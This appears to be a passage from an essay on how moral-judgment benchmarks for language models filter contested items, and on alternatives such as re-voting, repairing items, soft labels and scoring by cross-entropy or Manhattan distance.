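A high score on agreed items may also fail to predict how a model behaves, even when the behavior concerns the same items. Liang and colleagues tested this with the norms in ScopeBench. GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 short statements that each misstated who a norm applies to. Some presented a universal norm as one country's custom, some made a local custom everyone's duty, and some assigned a custom to the wrong country. The 21 models then assessed whether each statement was accurate. GPT-5.5 graded the replies and counted a reply as harmful if it accepted the error or added a new one.

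Across the 21 models, accuracy in sorting norms had practically no correlation with the rate of harmful replies (0.09, *p* = 0.69). The six models that sorted at least 97% of the norms correctly gave harmful replies 40–42% of the time, while GPT-4.1, the worst at sorting, did so 38.3% of the time. The three Llama models labeled fewer than 1% of the universal norms as specific, but accepted over 70% of the statements that tied those same norms to one country.

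With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.36 to 0.50, so sorting well might still help somewhat. "Harmful" is also a strong word for these replies. For one type of statement, GPT-5.5 had instructions to present a universal norm as if it "originates from or is unique to" one culture. A statement that a country's customs condemn torture is true of that country, and a model that accepts it may have missed only the hint that other countries differ. This type had the highest rate of harmful replies for 19 of the 21 models, with rates from 44% to 87%, compared with 41–71% for customs assigned to the wrong country and 2–17% for local customs turned into universal duties.

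Filtering didn't cause this gap, and restoring the deleted norms would not close it, since both tasks used norms that had passed the same vote. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) likewise found that scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict how well models reason about moral cases. Builders who want to know how a model behaves need to test that directly.

### Critics of moral benchmarks as such

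Some critics think filtering is irrelevant because no benchmark can measure ethics. LaCroix and Luccioni make the most systematic case for this view. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

Some critics object that philosophers construct moral dilemmas to have no right answer. In the trolley problem, most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a bridge to stop it. The pair is useful because it brings out a conflict between considerations, so scoring a model on it misses the purpose. This objection counts against benchmarks made of dilemmas but supports the filter in ETHICS, which exists to keep dilemmas out.

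They also argue that data on what people say they would do can't establish what anybody ought to do. That is correct, but using a benchmark only to predict people's judgments doesn't require inferring one from the other. The mistake is to report the score as a measure of how ethical a model is.

LaCroix and Luccioni's deepest objection is that a benchmark needs a ground truth, so its builders tacitly assume moral realism, the contested view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. But a filtered benchmark can use facts about people's judgments, such as that 95 of 100 readers condemned an act, and these hold whether or not moral realism is true. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept this, because they propose to replace talk of "ethics" with talk of values and to state whose values they are. On that reading, they object mainly to the benchmark's name and to missing information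 about the validator pool.

Finally, they point out that no dataset covers the world's endless rare situations. The same is true of tests for driving and medicine, and a benchmark with this gap is incomplete but still measures something. The problem is worse for a filtered set, because people are less likely to have a settled, shared opinion about a situation that hardly anyone has faced.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues criticize Delphi, a model that answers moral questions in free text. Its training data came from existing collections, including online forums, and contained judgments that were not about morality. They argue that Delphi can only approximate the judgments of the population behind its data. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) cites a related objection from the same group, that some attempts to train ethical models leave the values they encode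 unstated and mix conflicting ones.

A test can reasonably measure how closely a system approximates a population's judgments, provided that the builder says which population. Filtering for agreement also removes some of the conflicts between labels, but it does not identify the values behind the conflicts that remain. The criticism is harder to answer for a system like Delphi, which gives its verdicts to users, than for a test that only compares verdicts.

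### Claims that a filtered test supports

It would be fair to report that a model near the top of ETHICS agrees with English-speaking workers in three countries about 95 times in 100 on everyday cases they found clear. If a model scored only 70% on the same items, and the format wasn't at fault, it would be a poor choice for any job that involves moral judgment. The builder could say so without taking a side in any unresolved moral dispute.

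Published papers often claim more than such a test can measure. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, tests them on the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS and interprets higher accuracy as "stronger ethical alignment and more reliable moral reasoning", though the test does not check reasoning. The study also computes accuracy only over the scenarios on which a model gave a definite answer, so a model would lose no accuracy by declining to judge a difficult one. The scenarios had already been filtered for human agreement, and this filters them again by the tested model's willingness to answer.

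Comparing models takes more care than making claims about one model, because a lead of a point or two can come from the prompt or a few wrong labels. If one model scores 96% and another 85% with the same prompts, the first is better at predicting agreed verdicts. The scores don't show which would do better with Maya and her brother.

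## Ways to check labels without deleting contested items

To compare two models on cases like Maya's, a builder has to keep such cases in the test. An item can fail because its label is mistaken, its text is unclear, a validator slipped or people really disagree, and a filter rule treats all four the same way. A check that separates them could go like this:

1. Validators give their own verdict and a one-sentence reason before they see the candidate label. They can also answer "impossible to judge".
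2. If they can't judge an item, the builder repairs it and asks new people to vote. The builder deletes only what nobody can repair.
3. If all of them choose the candidate label, it becomes the gold label.
4. Every other item goes to more people. If almost all of them settle on a different answer, the builder changes the label. If they remain divided, the builder keeps the item with its votes and leaves it out of the accuracy score.

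Builders would lose far fewer items this way. SciNLI excluded about 740 sentence pairs because the majority chose a different label, and most of them could probably have stayed with the majority's label. In the Schwartz study, more annotators would vote on the 389 texts that the strict rule deletes.

### Repairing unclear items

The best example of repairing items instead of deleting them is *MORABLES*, a test in which a model reads a fable and picks its moral from five options. Two annotators independently answered each of the 709 questions, and could pick several options only if they found them equally good. The team reviewed every fable that both annotators got wrong. In all, it replaced the moral or a wrong option in 152 fables (21%) and kept all 709 in the benchmark.

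This works well for multiple-choice questions. If both annotators prefer a "wrong" moral to the real one, that option may be too good, and a builder can replace it without changing the fable. For Maya's item, a builder could similarly add the fact the validators were missing. One version could say that her brother always repays his debts and another that he never does, and people could vote on both.

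But repairing items can also push a test toward consensus. *MORABLES* replaced morals that reflected outdated values with updated ones that fit the story. Modern readers probably accept the new morals more easily, but the test no longer checks whether a model understands what the old storyteller meant. Similarly, a builder who adds facts to Maya's story until everybody agrees replaces a contested question with an easy one. Keeping the original item next to the repaired version avoids this.

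### How many votes it takes to change a label

Even when all three validators reject a label, changing it is often unsafe if the generator is good. In the earlier example, 80% of people accept the generator's labels on average, and acceptance rates follow Beta(4, 1). After three rejections the distribution is Beta(4, 4), so the best estimate is that half of all people accept the label. Among 1,000 candidates, about 29 would get three rejections. About 21 of those are contested, and only about 4 have a label that more than 70% of people reject. A builder who changed all 29 labels would mostly be replacing one side of a dispute with the other.

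This calculation assumes that the generator makes almost no obvious mistakes, such as labeling it "wrong" to return a lost phone. If it makes more of them, three rejections are stronger evidence that the label is wrong. The validators' reasons also help distinguish these mistakes from real disagreements.

More votes distinguish contested items from mislabeled ones, and the builder doesn't need them for every item. Collecting 20 votes on each of the 1,000 candidates takes 20,000 votes. Collecting three on each, then 17 more on only the 429 that were not unanimously confirmed, takes about 10,300. The extra votes cover all but 47 of the 232 contested items. Collecting 20 votes on a random sample of the unanimously confirmed items would show roughly how many contested items the first round missed.

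### Where contested items can go

The simplest choice is to keep contested items in the dataset with their votes. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) does this with 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgments from the Reddit forum that also supplied the longer ETHICS stories. It records how many people blamed the author, the other person, everybody or nobody. A fifth answer, "need more info", accounts for about 2% of the judgments and separates unclear stories from disputed ones. However, many stories have few votes. The median is eight, while Hendrycks and colleagues required at least 100 for the stories in their main set.

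Builders can also keep contested items in a separate collection, like the one for the disputed ETHICS stories, without changing the accuracy score. The 2020 models could hardly tell those stories from clear ones, probably because of a problem Lourie's team describes. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5, it may be predicting that half of people would say so, or it may have no idea what people would say. Hendrycks and colleagues used the models' uncertainty to detect disputed stories, which mixes the two, and they had trained the models only on clear cases. Lourie and colleagues had their models predict a range of possible vote shares, which separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Training such a model requires vote counts, which builders who publish only gold labels don't supply.

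Benchmark builders can also write contested items on purpose. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* for MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas that a later study filtered again. For the clear half, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, and three annotators judged whether one action was clearly better, which left 687. For the ambiguous half, the researchers wrote 100 dilemmas, used a model to expand them to 2,000 candidates, and kept 680 after their own review. They did not move the scenarios that annotators had found ambiguous into this half, and the paper reports no vote on whether people disagree about the 680.

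Most of the 28 models that Scherrer's team tested were uncertain on the ambiguous half, but seven, including GPT-4, leaned to one side by about 80 to 20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and a Google model also agreed closely with one another. For example, all four strongly preferred not to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Without human votes on these items, nobody can tell whether an 80 to 20 split is more one-sided than people's own answers.

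Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) built *DailyDilemmas* from actions that were already disputed. They took short descriptions from an existing collection of social norms, choosing those with an expected agreement of 50% or 75–90%, and had GPT-4 turn each into a dilemma. The final set has 1,360 dilemmas. The expected agreement applies only to the original action, though, and GPT-4 often added a new conflict. For example, it turned "staying at a stable job" into a story about an employee who finds out that the company hides a drug's harmful side effects. Benchmark builders who start from disputed actions therefore still need votes on the finished dilemmas. The selection seems to have worked in this case, since the three annotators in Shafiei's study split on 51 of the 100 dilemmas they judged.

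ScopeBench takes a smaller step. Liang and colleagues flag the 85 norms with a two-to-one vote as "near boundary" and publish the vote shares for every norm they kept. Because the filter had already deleted every norm with fewer than two votes, these shares can only be 100% or 67%, and the flags mark only the mildest disputes.

### Scoring a model against a split vote

A *soft label* is the distribution of human answers to an item, kept in place of a single gold label. Suppose that 60% of people think Maya did wrong and 40% don't. Model A gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6, and model B gives it 0.99. Accuracy counts only the likelier answer, so it rates them equal. *Cross-entropy*, a common score for soft labels, compares the probabilities with the human shares. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of *p*, then

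cross-entropy = −(0.6 × ln *p* + 0.4 × ln(1 − *p*)).

Lower is better. Model A gets 0.67 and model B gets 1.85, nearly all of it because B gave a probability of only 1% to an answer that 40% of people chose. Another score, the *Manhattan distance*, adds up the gaps between the model's probabilities and the human shares:

| Probability the model gives "wrong" | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
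|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (model B) | correct | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | correct | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 (model A) | correct | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | tie | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | incorrect | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The model at 0.4 is marked wrong on accuracy, although it is much closer to people than model B. Its cross-entropy is slightly better than that of the model at 0.8, which is equally far off but on the more popular side. A model that answers 0.5 to everything does almost as well as model A here, and the two are easy to tell apart only on items with more agreement. If 95% of people agree, a model that matches them has a cross-entropy of 0.20, while the one that always answers 0.5 has 0.69.

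Those figures also show that the best possible cross-entropy depends on the item. It is 0.67 at a 60/40 split, 0.20 at 95/5, and 0 when everybody agrees. Deleting contested items therefore improves a model's cross-entropy just as it improves accuracy, and Leonardelli and colleagues, who ran the 2023 competition on annotator disagreement, warn against comparing cross-entropy across datasets. Lourie's team developed a method that estimates the best possible cross-entropy from the votes. In a simulation with only three votes per item, its estimate was off by about 1%. For the team's own stories, the best possible cross-entropy was 0.74, and the best model they tested reached 1.03. Their paper is from 2020, so the model's figure is out of date, but the estimate of the best possible cross-entropy still applies.

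The Manhattan distance is easier to read, but with few votes it can give a better score to a model that exaggerates agreement. Suppose 90% of people accept a label and the builder collects five votes on each item. All five voters will accept the label 59% of the time. A model that correctly answers 0.9 then has an average distance of 0.24 from the recorded votes, while a model that wrongly answers 1.0 has an average distance of 0.20. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because the true share gives the best average result however few votes there are.

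A builder also needs the model's probabilities, and asking each question once isn't enough to estimate them. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, with three wordings and both orders of the two options, and collected ten replies per form for the ambiguous dilemmas. A model that always picks the first option seems certain if the options appear in only one order and evenly divided if they appear in both, though it has no view at all. Three small OpenAI models looked uncertain on the clear scenarios largely because their answers changed with the wording and the order. The researchers therefore report consistency across forms separately from uncertainty within one form.

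### What competitions on disagreement have found

The main tests of soft-label scoring are three competitions called Learning With Disagreements. In 2021, more than 100 teams downloaded the data, but few entered. In 2023, the organizers scored entries by both cross-entropy and F1, a measure related to accuracy.

The two rankings were broadly similar but differed where people disagreed. On the most evenly divided items, the single answers of the 14 best systems were wrong 46% of the time. The organizers had assigned the gold label at random when votes were tied, so no system could be expected to do better than chance on ties. On a set of Arabic tweets about women, two teams shared the highest F1 score but came joint 14th of 23 teams by cross-entropy. Their cross-entropy of 0.666 was barely better than the 0.693 a system would get by giving every tweet a probability of 0.5, while the leaders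 reached 0.469. These results show that a model can predict the majority well and still misjudge how divided people are. They are weaker evidence about which methods work, because the seven best teams wrote no papers.

For the third round, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) dropped F1 altogether. It also replaced cross-entropy, citing earlier work on its counterintuitive behavior, with the Manhattan distance for most categories and a related measure for rating scales. The tasks covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and the relation between two sentences, and systems had to predict either the distribution of answers or each annotator's answer.

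Predicting each annotator's labels has proved a good way to estimate how labels are distributed across annotators. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model examples of one annotator's earlier labels and had it predict that person's next one. Pooling these predictions gave competitive soft labels. Sorensen and Choi took a similar approach in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), after training their model on more than 40 datasets in which people disagree. Both methods require data that shows which votes came from the same person, so vote totals are not enough.

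None of the three rounds asked for moral verdicts. Russo and colleagues found that models' moral verdicts were furthest from people's on the dilemmas that divided people most. Ren and colleagues conclude from their work on moral tweets that a classifier trained on majority labels may look accurate while hiding the differences between people.

### Objections to keeping the votes

A handful of votes can be a poor estimate of what a population thinks. If 60% of people hold a view, the standard error of an estimate from *n* votes is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*), which is 0.22 for five votes and 0.07 for fifty. The minority view wins 32% of the time with five votes and about 6% of the time with fifty.

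The objection is right about single items, but it applies even more strongly to gold labels, which reduce the same five votes to one answer and hide the uncertainty. Averaging cross-entropy over a whole test cancels out much of the error, so 1,000 items with five votes each can compare two models well even if the split on any one item remains uncertain.

More votes don't help if the voters don't represent the population. The three people who labeled the Arabic tweets were a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman, chosen to cover a range of views. We can't estimate what Arabic speakers think from a two-to-one vote among them.

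Noise can also be mistaken for pluralism. If a fifth of all votes are random clicks between two answers, an item on which everybody agrees will show a 90 to 10 split. A builder who keeps every vote will treat the 10 percent as a minority opinion and give credit to models that reproduce it. The 2025 competition has a version of this problem. One of its datasets contains 500 sentence pairs for which Weber-Genzel's team collected two rounds of judgments. The organizers used only the first-round labels, so systems were scored on predicting some labels that the annotators later withdrew.

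The best way to check labels is with methods that don't depend on agreement, such as second votes, written reasons and a few questions with obvious answers. Screening people by how often they agree with others, as Lourie's team did for a set of paired actions, risks excluding careful people with unusual views. Having all annotators label some of the same items also helps. In the tweets that Ren and colleagues used, some groups of annotators had no items in common, so the data couldn't fully separate strict annotators from difficult tweets.

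The third objection is that the score rewards a chatbot for copying the split in people's judgments. If 60% of people think Maya did wrong, a chatbot that matched this split would tell a random six in ten users that she did wrong and the rest that she didn't. A good adviser would give every user the same account of why people disagree. And if most people in some place approve of treating a minority badly, an adviser shouldn't copy them.

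This objection is correct, and it limits what soft labels can be used for. They measure whether a model knows how people judge, which a builder can test directly by asking it what share of people would blame Maya. Whether the model gives good advice needs a separate test. Lourie and colleagues similarly describe their work as predicting a community's judgments, and warn that one community's norms may not suit another. Accuracy on gold labels has the same problem, since it rewards a model for siding with the majority every time.

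### What builders can report at little cost

Even a builder who prefers to delete contested items can publish most of what readers need to judge the effect. Nearly all of it is already in the builder's files:

- **The retention rate at each step.** Scherrer and colleagues report that 1,142 scenarios became 687, but not how many of the 455 were duplicates and how many were ambiguous.
- **The reason for each deletion.** One extra column is enough, with entries such as "duplicate", "impossible to judge", "different label" and "divided".
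- **The votes on deleted items.** Liang and colleagues collected 3,066 votes on the norms they discarded, each with a written justification, and could still publish them.
- **The validator pool.** Readers need to know the validators' countries and languages, how the builder recruited them, and whether they saw the candidate label. If there are only a few validators, age, nationality and education together could identify someone, so the builder should describe the group.
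- **Scores by consensus level.** The organizers of the 2023 competition sorted items into three levels of agreement and scored each level separately. With only three votes per item, a builder can still report unanimous and two-to-one items separately.
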